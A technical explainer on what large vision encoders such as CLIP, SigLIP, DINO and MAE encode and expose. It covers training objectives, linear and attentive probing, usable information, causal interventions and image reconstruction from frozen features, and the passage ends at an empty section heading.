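# Interpreting the internal representations of large vision encoders

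## How a vision encoder turns an image into vectors

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other systems use in place of the pixels. People who build a photo search engine, a medical classifier or a chatbot that answers questions about pictures usually build on the output of an encoder that somebody else trained on millions or billions of images. The best-known families are CLIP, from OpenAI, SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, and DINO, from Meta. Training, rather than a human designer, determines what each number in the vectors means, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the vectors encode.

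CLIP was released in 2021 and is still widely used. The newest SigLIP and DINO models in 2026 comparisons are SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, both released in 2025. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) studies them alongside CLIP and DINOv2, and *PoseBench* (2026) lists DINOv3 as the latest model to scale up the DINO method.

### From pixels to tokens

Most of these encoders are vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) fed pieces of an image, instead of words, to a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. Their smallest version, ViT-Base, is a convenient example, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

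A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. The network cuts it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers, and one learned matrix, the same for every patch, maps them to a vector of 768 entries called the patch token. (The two figures match only by coincidence; ViT-Large uses 1,024 entries.) The network adds a learned position vector to each token to mark where its patch lies. At the start of training, these position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data that patch 15 is directly below patch 1. The network also places a CLS token at the front of the sequence, a vector that belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every image.

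The 197 tokens then pass through the 12 layers. Each layer holds an attention module and a feedforward module (a small two-layer network, or MLP):

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

$z_\ell$ stands for all the tokens after layer $\ell$, and LN is a normalisation that puts each vector on a standard scale. Attention moves information between tokens. It has 12 parallel parts, called attention heads. In each head, every token receives a weighted mixture of vectors computed from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the image. The feedforward module processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 3,072 entries, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 768.

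Each module adds its output to a token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. The CLS token after the last layer is therefore its starting value plus 12 attention outputs plus 12 feedforward outputs, and a researcher can ask how much any one of those terms contributed. Since the starting value is the same for every image, any information the CLS token holds about this photograph must have come in through attention. Patch tokens also take in information from other tokens through attention, so by the last layer the token for a square of sky may carry information about the bird elsewhere in the picture.

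Many users want a single vector for the whole image, and encoders pool their tokens into one in different ways. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the CLS token from the final layer. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) used attention pooling, in which a small extra module learns how to weight the tokens. Other systems average the patch tokens. In ViT-Base, the 196 patch tokens together hold exactly as many numbers as the input image. The pooled vector holds 1/196 of that, so it can easily lose detail that is present in the patch tokens.

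The choice of layer also matters. *Perception Encoder*, which describes a recent image-text encoder from Meta, reports that the encoder's best general-purpose vectors are in the intermediate layers rather than at the output. "The representation" of an image can therefore refer to many different vectors, so anyone making a claim about what an encoder encodes has to specify the layer and the tokens.

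### What each kind of training rewards

The architecture leaves the content of the vectors open. What fills them is the training objective, the number that training tries to make small.

Supervised classification is the older baseline. People label images with categories, and training adjusts the network until a classifier on top of the CLS token predicts the labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used up to 303 million images in about 18,000 classes. After further training on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories, their largest model reached 88.55 per cent accuracy. This training favours features that separate the classes. It neither favours nor penalises encoding other details, such as which way a dog is facing, so these may survive as a by-product. For this objective and every one below, we can infer from the training what an encoder probably encodes well, but much less about what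 else it encodes.

CLIP dispenses with fixed categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. They first tried to predict the words of each caption and found this too slow, so they moved to an easier task, picking out which caption goes with which image. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, scaled to length 1. Write $x_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ for the vector of its caption. For a batch of $N$ pairs the loss is

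$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The product $x_i\cdot y_j$ measures how well image $i$ and caption $j$ match, and $t$ is a learned scale. The left-hand term is small when the image matches its own caption better than any other caption in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when the caption matches its own image better than any other image. Each batch held 32,768 pairs.

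CLIP's training loss rewards any information that distinguishes an image's caption from thousands of others. If most of the other captions in the batch describe cars, weddings and soup, "dog on a beach" is enough to identify the right one, and encoding the number of dogs lowers the loss only when another caption differs on that point. This suggests that CLIP should be good at the things people name in captions and weaker on counts and exact positions, but we can't establish this from the loss alone.

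SigLIP keeps the matching task and changes the arithmetic. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treated every combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\mathrm{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

The label $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The learned offset $b$ starts at −10 because nearly all combinations are mismatches, and training would otherwise begin with a large correction. The sigmoid loss's advantages over CLIP's are mainly practical. It uses less memory because no term needs a sum over the whole batch, and it performs better at small batch sizes, though the gap mostly closes at large ones. There is little reason to expect the two losses by themselves to produce representations with very different content.

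DINO uses no text at all. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, sets out the procedure, which goes by the name of self-distillation. Two copies of the encoder, a student and a teacher, receive different views of one image. The views are two large crops and several small ones, with random changes of colour and blur. The teacher receives only the large crops, the student receives all of them, and training adjusts the student so that its output for one view matches the teacher's output for another:

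$$L_{\mathrm{DINO}} = \sum_{x\in\{g_1,g_2\}}\;\sum_{x'\in V,\;x'\neq x} H\big(P_t(x),P_s(x')\big)$$

$V$ is the set of all views, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the large crops, $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and student's outputs as probability distributions, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every image, so the method subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs and sharpens them towards a few large values.

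DINO's training therefore rewards information that stays constant between a whole scene and a fragment of it, even when colour and focus change. The encoder may well still retain colour, because the loss acts on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which users throw away. Scardecchia explains that the head is there so that users can take the representation from just before the stage where information collapses.

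DINOv2 adds a loss on individual patches, which trains the student to match the teacher's vectors at positions hidden from the student. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, kept this combination of losses and scaled the model from 1.1 to 6.7 billion parameters, with a core training set of 1.7 billion images selected from a pool of about 17 billion. They also added a loss term that stops the similarities between patches from degrading in long training runs. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that such a term does not explicitly require pixel-level properties to stay recoverable. Most people use smaller models that Siméoni and colleagues trained to imitate the large one.

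*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder, or MAE. Training hides 75 per cent of the patches at random, which leaves 49 of the 196 in our photograph. The encoder processes only those 49, and a small decoder then predicts the missing pixels, with the squared error on the hidden patches as the loss. This rewards the encoder for keeping anything that helps to predict pixels, including texture and lighting, but not for putting it in a form that a simple classifier could use. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on the frozen output of a ViT-Large trained this way reached 73.5 per cent accuracy. When He and colleagues also retrained the last of the 24 layers, accuracy rose to 81.0 per cent. The 23 layers below had not changed, so their output already contained the information behind the extra 7.5 points, but the linear classifier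 at the end could not use it.

These families now overlap. SigLIP 2 combines the sigmoid loss with captioning and bounding-box prediction, and adds DINO-style self-distillation and masked prediction for the last fifth of training. When it differs from CLIP, it is hard to tell which part of its training is responsible.

### The frozen backbone and its readers

An encoder whose weights stay fixed while others build on it is a frozen backbone. The attraction is largely economic, since one pass through the network can serve many tasks. Any procedure that extracts information from the vectors is a readout, and the simplest trained one is the linear probe:

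$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,h(x) + b)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the frozen representation of image $x$, and training adjusts only the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$. The softmax turns scores into probabilities over the possible answers. Probes that predict a quantity such as depth omit the softmax. Researchers routinely compare encoders this way. For example, *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) applies linear probes to 24 frozen backbones to compare how well they separate real faces from photographs or masks held up to a camera.

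Segmentation and depth estimation need a prediction for each part of the image, so their readouts use the patch tokens. Siméoni and colleagues used a single linear layer to label every pixel by category on the ADE20k test, which is scored by the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions. DINOv3 scored 55.9 and SigLIP 2 scored 42.7. The comparison is a little unfair because DINOv3 is several times larger, but DINOv2 is about the size of SigLIP 2 and still scored 49.5.

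Vision-language models use the same kind of vectors differently. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how an adaptor in DeepSeek-VL2 maps the output of a partly SigLIP-based encoder into a sequence of visual tokens for the language model. The encoder is not always frozen in such systems; the same paper describes a training stage that updates a CLIP encoder together with the language model. The ranking of encoders can reverse when a language model receives their output. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks about 200 entries, and nine of the twelve in places 189 to 200 are DINO, DINOv2 or MAE encoders. Most of those nine are small or old, though one of the MAE models has 3 billion parameters.

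*Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) attached frozen encoders, including a SigLIP and a small DINOv2, to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The encoder that worked best with a small control model was not reliably the best with a larger one. Rankings can also change with the choice of layers. In *DDxBasis* (2026), a study of medical images, the specialised encoder MedSigLIP performed best on every dataset when the probe used only the last layer. When the readout combined the layers, DINOv3 came out ahead on three datasets and tied on a fourth. It is therefore risky to call a representation good without specifying the model or probe that uses it.

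CLIP and SigLIP also allow zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled images. It turns each class name into a short text such as "a photo of a dog", encodes it with the text encoder, and assigns the image to the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. This is another linear classifier, but its weights come from the text encoder instead of from training examples. The best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 per cent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Almost 5 points of that came from better wording of the class descriptions and averaging over 80 such wordings, without changing the image vectors. On most datasets, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points lower than that of a linear probe on the same features. Radford and colleagues also found zero-shot CLIP weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car. Given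 the gap between zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy, a poor zero-shot score is weak evidence that the image vectors lack the number or the distance.

Anyone who uses an encoder as part of a larger system faces the same difficulty. Suppose a vision-language model reports three cups on a table that holds four. The encoder may have lost the number before its output, in which case only a different encoder or a different layer will help. The number may be present in a form that the adaptor cannot extract, in which case a better readout would be enough. Or the number may be easy to extract, but the language model answers based on what tables usually look like, in which case work on the encoder would not help. The wrong answer is identical in all three cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

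## What it means for a representation to contain, expose or use information

The cups could have been miscounted because the encoder lost the number, the adaptor could not extract it, or the language model ignored it. Saying "the encoder represents the number of cups" could mean denying any one of these explanations. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, doubted that they could agree on a single definition of a representation. Instead they separated whether an internal state carries information, whether its format makes that information usable, and whether the system uses it. They also consider whether the information is useful for a goal, which matters less here because people who reuse a frozen encoder bring their own goals. Under their loosest definition, which sets a very low bar for an encoder, a state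 represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

### Containing information

Let $X$ be the image, $Z$ its representation and $Y$ a property of the image, such as the number of cups. The information that $Z$ contains about $Y$ is their mutual information:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the property's value. $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Z$ and has unlimited computing power. If tables hold one, two, three or four cups equally often, $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. A representation that determines the number of cups contains both bits, and one that determines only whether the number is odd or even contains 1 bit.

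Each layer of an encoder computes its output from the output of the layer before it and from nothing else about the image. The data processing inequality then applies:

$$I(Z_{\ell+1};Y) \le I(Z_{\ell};Y)$$

If the number of cups in an image is lost after layer 5, no later layer can recover it, and neither can the adaptor or the language model. Any count the language model gives is then a guess based on whatever other information is left. The data processing inequality applies to all the tokens of a layer together, so a single token can still gain information. For example, the CLS token gains information when attention copies it from the patch tokens.

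As a practical test, mutual information is far too easy to pass. Pixel values are discrete, and an encoder without randomness turns them into real numbers. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) treat such an encoder as injective, meaning that two different inputs never get identical outputs. An injective encoder loses no information, whatever its weights are. To compare small encoders by mutual information, they first had to add noise to the outputs. Some encoders do give different inputs identical outputs, for example when a narrow layer sets many values to exactly zero, but this should be rare among 150,000 real numbers. By this test, the patch tokens almost always contain the number of cups, even if the only trace of the fourth cup is in the sixth decimal place.

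### Exposing information

What most people want to know is whether a realistic reader could get the number out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the reader with unlimited computing power by a stated family of predictors $\mathcal V$, for example all linear classifiers:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$$

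A predictor $f$ takes in a representation and returns a probability for every possible answer, and $f[Z](Y)$ is the probability it assigns to the true one. The penalty $-\log_2 f[Z](Y)$ is 0 if that probability is one, 1 bit if it is one half, and grows without limit as it approaches zero. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$ is the lowest average penalty that the family can approach, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the same quantity for predictors that receive no representation. Subtracting the first from the second gives the usable information, which Xu and colleagues call $\mathcal V$-information. They require the family to include predictors that ignore their input, so access to $Z$ cannot raise the lowest average penalty and the measure is never negative.

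If the family $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals the variance of $Y$ times $R^2$, the share of that variance explained. A statement about usable information therefore means little without a specified family.

Usable information can grow from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from the ciphertext, so both have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But a language model of ordinary size can extract almost no information about the topic from the ciphertext and a great deal from the decrypted text. Baker and colleagues give a biological example, in which the signals leaving the retina carry information about which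 object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before a linear decoder can extract it. Neither case violates the data processing inequality, because the processing adds no information about $Y$ and only makes the existing information easier for the same predictor to extract.

Usable information is also easier to estimate in practice than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of entries. Xu and colleagues prove that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information if the family of predictors is not too complex. A linear probe's score on new images is, in effect, such an estimate for linear predictors. Richer families need more care because a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. Control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, are one way to check for this.

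### A worked example

Suppose that a representation consists of two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, and that the property is $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | $a+b-2ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The property equals 1 in half of cases, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing both bits removes all uncertainty about the property, so the mutual information between the two bits and the property is 1 bit.

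A linear probe computes a score $s = w_1a + w_2b + c$ and converts it to a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the property is 1. Write $s_{ab}$ for the score of each input. Its average penalty is

$$L=\tfrac14\left[\log_2(1+e^{s_{00}})+\log_2(1+e^{s_{11}})+\log_2(1+e^{-s_{01}})+\log_2(1+e^{-s_{10}})\right]$$

Because the score is linear, $s_{00}+s_{11}=s_{01}+s_{10}$ for any choice of weights, so the four exponents add up to zero. The function $\log_2(1+e^u)$ is convex, so its average over the four exponents is at least its value at their mean, $u=0$. Hence $L\ge\log_2 2=1$ bit. A probe with no input also has a loss of 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits.

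Accuracy can be misleading when the label is the XOR of two bits. The linear rule "answer 1 unless both bits are 0" is right in three cases out of four, even though the information usable by a linear probe is zero. No linear probe can assign probabilities that score better on average than a coin toss, because confidence that raises its total score on three inputs lowers its score on the fourth by at least as much.

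With the product $ab$ as a third feature, the property is a linear function of the features, $a+b-2ab$, as the last column of the table shows. A probe with the score $k(a+b-2ab-\tfrac12)$ classifies every input correctly, and its penalty approaches 0 as $k$ grows, so the linearly usable information is now 1 bit. (For a probe fitted by least squares, $R^2$ rises from 0 to 1.) The mutual information is still 1 bit, because $a$ and $b$ determine $ab$. A network can compute $ab$ with one hidden unit, because $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ equals $ab$ for all four inputs.

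Something similar appears to happen in real systems. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) uses linear probes to read the colour an object usually has, such as yellow for a banana. In the vision-language model Molmo, whose encoder started out as a CLIP model, the probes could read canonical colour only weakly from the encoder's output after the whole system had been trained. From the first layer of the language model onwards, they could read it nearly as well as from the original CLIP. The language model receives the image through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained the information, unless the accompanying text gave the answer away. Probing the encoder alone could easily have suggested that training had erased it. PaliGemma's encoder changed less during training and showed no comparable drop.

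### Using information

Probes measure what information can be extracted from a representation, but the system that receives the representation may not use that information. A system uses the information about $Y$ in a representation if changing only that information changes the system's output. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires intervening inside the network.

Ablation removes something from the representation, usually by replacing a vector, or its component along one direction, with zero or with an average over many images. If the output changes, the system depended on what was removed. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a source and a target, copies selected vectors from the source run into the target run, and checks whether the target's output moves towards the source's. For example, if the source photograph shows four cups and the target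 shows three, the researcher would check whether the copied vectors change the target's answer from "three" to "four".

Take the representation $(a, b, ab)$ again and consider three systems that read it. The first outputs $a+b-2ab$, the XOR of $a$ and $b$. Setting $ab$ to zero changes its answer for $a=b=1$ from 0 to 2, so it uses the product. The second outputs only $a$. The same ablation leaves its answers unchanged, although a linear probe on its input reads the XOR perfectly. The third ignores $ab$ but computes the XOR from $a$ and $b$ with its own hidden unit, so the ablation does not change its answers either. An ablation without effect therefore shows only that the system does not need that particular copy of the information.

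Ablation can also put a network in a state that never occurs in normal operation. Here it produced $(1,1,0)$ and an output of 2, although XOR can only be 0 or 1. A real network may respond to an impossible state in ways that have little to do with how it usually works. Patching can cause the same problem. Copying only the product from a source $(1,1,1)$ into a target $(1,0,0)$ gives the impossible state $(1,0,1)$ and an output of −1. Copying both $b$ and the product gives $(1,1,1)$ and the source's answer, 0. Someone who patches a vision encoder has to choose tokens and layers without knowing which ones need to be copied together.

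*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows how much this choice matters. The study took pairs of charts with different correct answers, intervened on selected image tokens at different layers of the vision encoder, and counted how often the answer for one chart switched to the answer for the other. In deeper layers, the tokens for the plotted dots became less important relative to the full set of tokens, while the remaining tokens kept or gained importance. Attention had presumably spread the information across the image, so patching only the dot tokens in a late layer could fail to switch the answer even though the language model relied heavily on the dots' positions.

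Whether information is used also depends on the system that receives the vectors. The same frozen vectors might feed a depth estimator that relies on a direction and a language model that ignores it. If a system uses a piece of information from the vectors, the encoder must have put it there, but we learn very little about the encoder when a system doesn't use it.

### Rebuilding the image from frozen features

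A probe tests one property at a time, and researchers have to choose that property in advance. To gauge the total content, they train a decoder to rebuild the whole image from the frozen representation. This amounts to measuring usable information with the image as the property and the decoder as the predictor. Spiridonov and colleagues rebuilt the input patches of single layers in convolutional networks, an older architecture. They interpreted their scores as lower bounds on what a stronger decoder could recover.

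In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used a fairly small decoder, made of four transformer blocks followed by upsampling layers, to reconstruct images from an encoder's features. The decoder receives the last-layer feature vector for every patch, each scaled to length 1. They trained it to minimise squared pixel error on 115,000 COCO photographs, and scored each reconstruction by how similar its CLIP or SigLIP 2 embedding was to that of the original image.

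SigLIP 2 features gave better reconstructions than SigLIP features at all four resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute this to the image-based tasks in SigLIP 2's training, since the two families share an architecture. That is plausible, but the training data also differed, because SigLIP was trained on only the English part of its collection and SigLIP 2 on a multilingual one. In a wider comparison, encoders with image-based training and higher input resolution did better. The two causes are hard to separate there because the segmentation encoder SAM produces 4,096 tokens per image and the CLIP models produce 196.

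The scoring method works better for broad comparisons than for details. A reconstruction with three cups instead of four might score almost as high as a correct one.

Their most interesting experiment concerns colour. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs, encoded both versions, and solved for the single matrix $Q$ that best maps every original token to its swapped counterpart:

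$$z^{*}=Qz,\qquad Q^{\top}Q=I,\qquad QQ=I$$

The first condition makes $Q$ preserve lengths and angles. The second makes $Q$ its own inverse, to match the fact that swapping the channels twice restores the photograph. Allakhverdov and colleagues call such operations rotations, though strictly a matrix of this kind leaves some directions unchanged and reverses the others. When they applied $Q$ to the features of new photographs and decoded the result, it looked almost identical to the reconstruction of a photograph whose channels had been swapped in the pixels. When they fitted a linear map without either condition, its eigenvalues still clustered near +1 and −1, so the structure does not come only from the conditions.

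The experiment suggests that the representation contains colour in an accessible format, because one linear map, the same at every position, can edit it. The experiment also shows that the decoder uses this information, but a language model that receives the same tokens might not.

### What a successful reconstruction proves

Allakhverdov and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the features of greyscale photographs to the features of their colour versions. On new greyscale photographs, it produced convincing colours for skin, grass, trees and sky. They see this as evidence that the feature space encodes knowledge about what things look like. But the new photographs contained no colour. Once the features had indicated grass, the fitted map and the decoder supplied the green, based on other photographs. A reconstruction can therefore be correct about a detail that was missing from the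 encoder's input.

This matters even more for decoders built to produce attractive pictures. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) paired frozen encoders with trained decoders so that image generators could work in the encoders' feature spaces. Their training loss combines pixel error, a measure of perceptual similarity and an adversarial term, which rewards output that a second network cannot distinguish from real photographs. They report rFID, which compares the statistics of all reconstructions with those of all originals. The table lists rFID alongside the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet. SD-VAE, the image compressor that many image generators use, is trained only for reconstruction.

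| Encoder | rFID (lower is better) | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

The SD-VAE row illustrates the gap between content and exposure. SD-VAE's vectors contain enough information to rebuild an image in which a person could recognise the object, but a linear probe identifies the category correctly only 8 per cent of the time. Of the three pretrained encoders, MAE gives the best reconstructions but the lowest probe accuracy.

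The rFID column is weaker evidence about content than it looks. If a decoder cannot recover the exact pattern of a dog's fur, training it to minimise squared error pushes it towards the average of all the possibilities, which is a blur. Adding an adversarial loss pushes it towards sharp, believable fur, which also improves rFID, because rFID never compares an image with its own original. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports PSNR, which compares each reconstruction with its original pixel by pixel. The standard method scored an rFID of 0.60, slightly better than SD-VAE's, but a PSNR of 18.93 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 11 per cent of the full brightness range. *DecQ* (2026) reports that a decoder on SigLIP 2 features sometimes keeps the general impression of written text but gets its colours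 wrong.

*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) uses a decoder to reconstruct images from only the four register tokens found in some versions of DINOv2. These are extra vectors that, like the CLS token, don't correspond to any image patch. The decoder produced images of 256 by 256 pixels, with honeycomb texture, foliage and blue sky in roughly the right places. In a ViT-Base, the four tokens contain 3,072 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the image. The registers evidently carry a good deal of information about the scene as a whole, but the decoder was trained on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 categories, and much of the fine texture probably comes from that training.

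Strictly speaking, a representation that identifies grass contains information about green, because grass is usually green. But we usually want to know whether it contains the colour of this particular object beyond what the category implies. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which counts only what a predictor gains about $Y$ when it already has another variable $W$, here the category. The practical equivalent is to test whether the representation preserves details that are unusual for the category. The reconstructions of photographs with red and blue swapped are good evidence because a decoder trained on ordinary photographs would not produce those colours from the category alone.

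Successful reconstruction also doesn't show that training taught the encoder to keep the detail. *LongCat-Next* (2026) argues that the residual stream preserves a path for low-level signals because each module adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. If so, some of the recoverable detail comes from the architecture, and random feature maps can serve as a baseline for how much.

### What a failed reconstruction proves

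*Readout Representation* (2025) tried to recover images from CLIP without a decoder trained on photographs, by searching for an image whose features match the given ones. The search was unstable across CLIP's layers and often produced an image of a single colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues used a trained decoder to obtain recognisable images from the last layer of other CLIP models, so the single-colour images most likely reflect a failure of the search.

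*DINO-Tok* (2025) argues more carefully that the final features of a DINO encoder lack fine structure and that a larger decoder cannot compensate. With the encoder frozen and only its final features as input, increasing the decoder from 125 to 268 million parameters raised PSNR only from 19.44 to 19.56. The smaller decoder reached 25.07 when given features from several layers. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in DINOv3. Summing the outputs of the last 23 of its 24 layers raised PSNR to 27.03, while linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 85.39 to 85.24 per cent.

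These results make it likely that fine detail is much harder to recover from the last layer than from earlier ones, but they don't show that it is gone. Doubling a decoder's size tests only one possible weakness, and a decoder of the same type trained on the same data could miss the same information at either size. Likewise, in the XOR example, no amount of training lets a linear probe extract the bit that a single hidden unit would reveal.

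How well a decoder can reconstruct an image from a representation depends heavily on the decoder's training data. Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, kept one SigLIP 2 encoder frozen and changed only the data used to train its decoder. With ImageNet alone, the rFID on images of rendered text was 2.640, and the decoder failed to reproduce the fine shapes of letters. Adding web and synthetic images, which raised the total from 1.3 million to 64 million, lowered the rFID only to 2.406. Adding another 9 million images of rendered text lowered it to 1.621. The encoder's vectors were the same throughout, so at least part of the original failure came from the decoder. Some of the improvement may still come from letters that look more convincing but are wrong. rFID cannot distinguish these from correct letters, but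 comparing the words in each reconstruction with those in the original would.

Even a faithful reconstruction may miss what a user cares about, because pixel error gives most weight to large differences in brightness and colour. The fourth cup on a crowded table may occupy only a few dozen pixels, so a decoder could leave it out with almost no increase in error. Reconstruction quality and mutual information can also rank filters differently. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated mutual information and the best possible linear reconstruction for simplified models of image patches in a small convolutional network. In 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters, the filters with more mutual information gave the worse reconstruction.

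## How the choice of probe changes the answer

To score an encoder with a linear probe, researchers must choose which layer to read, which vector to take from that layer, how to merge the tokens into one vector, how flexible to make the probe and how heavily to penalise large weights. Each choice can change the score by several points, and some change which encoder scores highest, although papers often present the score as a property of the encoder alone.

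### Pooling the tokens

A probe that reads only the CLS token or the average of the patch tokens puts an encoder such as MAE at a disadvantage. MAE's loss acts on individual patches, so training doesn't push the encoder to gather information about the image's category in one token. Averaging doesn't solve this, because in a photo of a dog on a lawn, it mixes the few patches that show the dog with all the patches that show the lawn.

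In attentive probing, the probe also learns which patches to weight. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) proposes a version with a set of learned query vectors $u_1,\dots,u_M$:

$$a_j=\mathrm{softmax}(X^{\top}u_j),\qquad y_j=W_jX\,a_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the frozen patch tokens. The product $X^{\top}u_j$ gives each patch a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The learned matrix $W_j$ maps the weighted average of the patches to a short vector $y_j$. A linear classifier takes the concatenated $y_j$ as input.

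The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three readouts. The first, k-NN, requires no training and labels each image using its nearest neighbours among the labelled images. CAPI is a recent masked model. BYOL, which uses a convolutional network here, is an older method that compares different views of an image, as DINO does.

| Encoder | k-NN | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% |
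| BYOL (ResNet-50) | 64.8% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| CAPI-L | 76.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| CLIP-L | 77.2% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| SigLIP-L | 83.7% | 84.1% | 86.1% |
| DINOv2-L | 83.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| SigLIP 2-L | 84.4% | 85.2% | 87.0% |
| DINOv3-L | 85.3% | 86.6% | 87.1% |

With attentive probing, MAE overtakes BYOL and CAPI overtakes CLIP, which the paper presents as a challenge to the view that masked models are weaker. But the margins are thin and the pairs are poorly matched. The MAE encoder has more than three times as many parameters as BYOL's, and CAPI trained on ImageNet itself while CLIP trained on images from the web. The size of the gains is better evidence. MAE-B gains 7.9 points and the smaller MAE model gains 17.2, while DINOv2-L and DINOv3-L gain half a point or less. SigLIP also moves from 1.1 points behind DINOv2 to 0.5 ahead. Its linear score comes from averaged patch tokens, but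 SigLIP models have their own attention module for pooling, so averaging probably put them at a disadvantage.

Probe size alone doesn't explain the gains. For MAE-B, replacing the plain average with a weighted one, which takes a single query of 768 numbers, raised accuracy from 66.7 to 71.7 per cent. Another variant reached 70.3 per cent with about a quarter of the linear probe's parameters. Still, an attentive probe does some work that a linear probe can't, because the weights in its average depend on the image. The queries that contributed most to accuracy put most of their weight inside the box around the object. The probe had in effect learned to find the object, which is impossible from the averaged vector alone.

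The low k-NN scores of masked models should also be interpreted with care, because k-NN compares whole vectors, and any large variation unrelated to the category can change which images are neighbours. A trained probe can learn to ignore such variation. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) removed variation due to patch position from these models' vectors, and the scores of linear and attentive probes barely changed.

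### Layer and module

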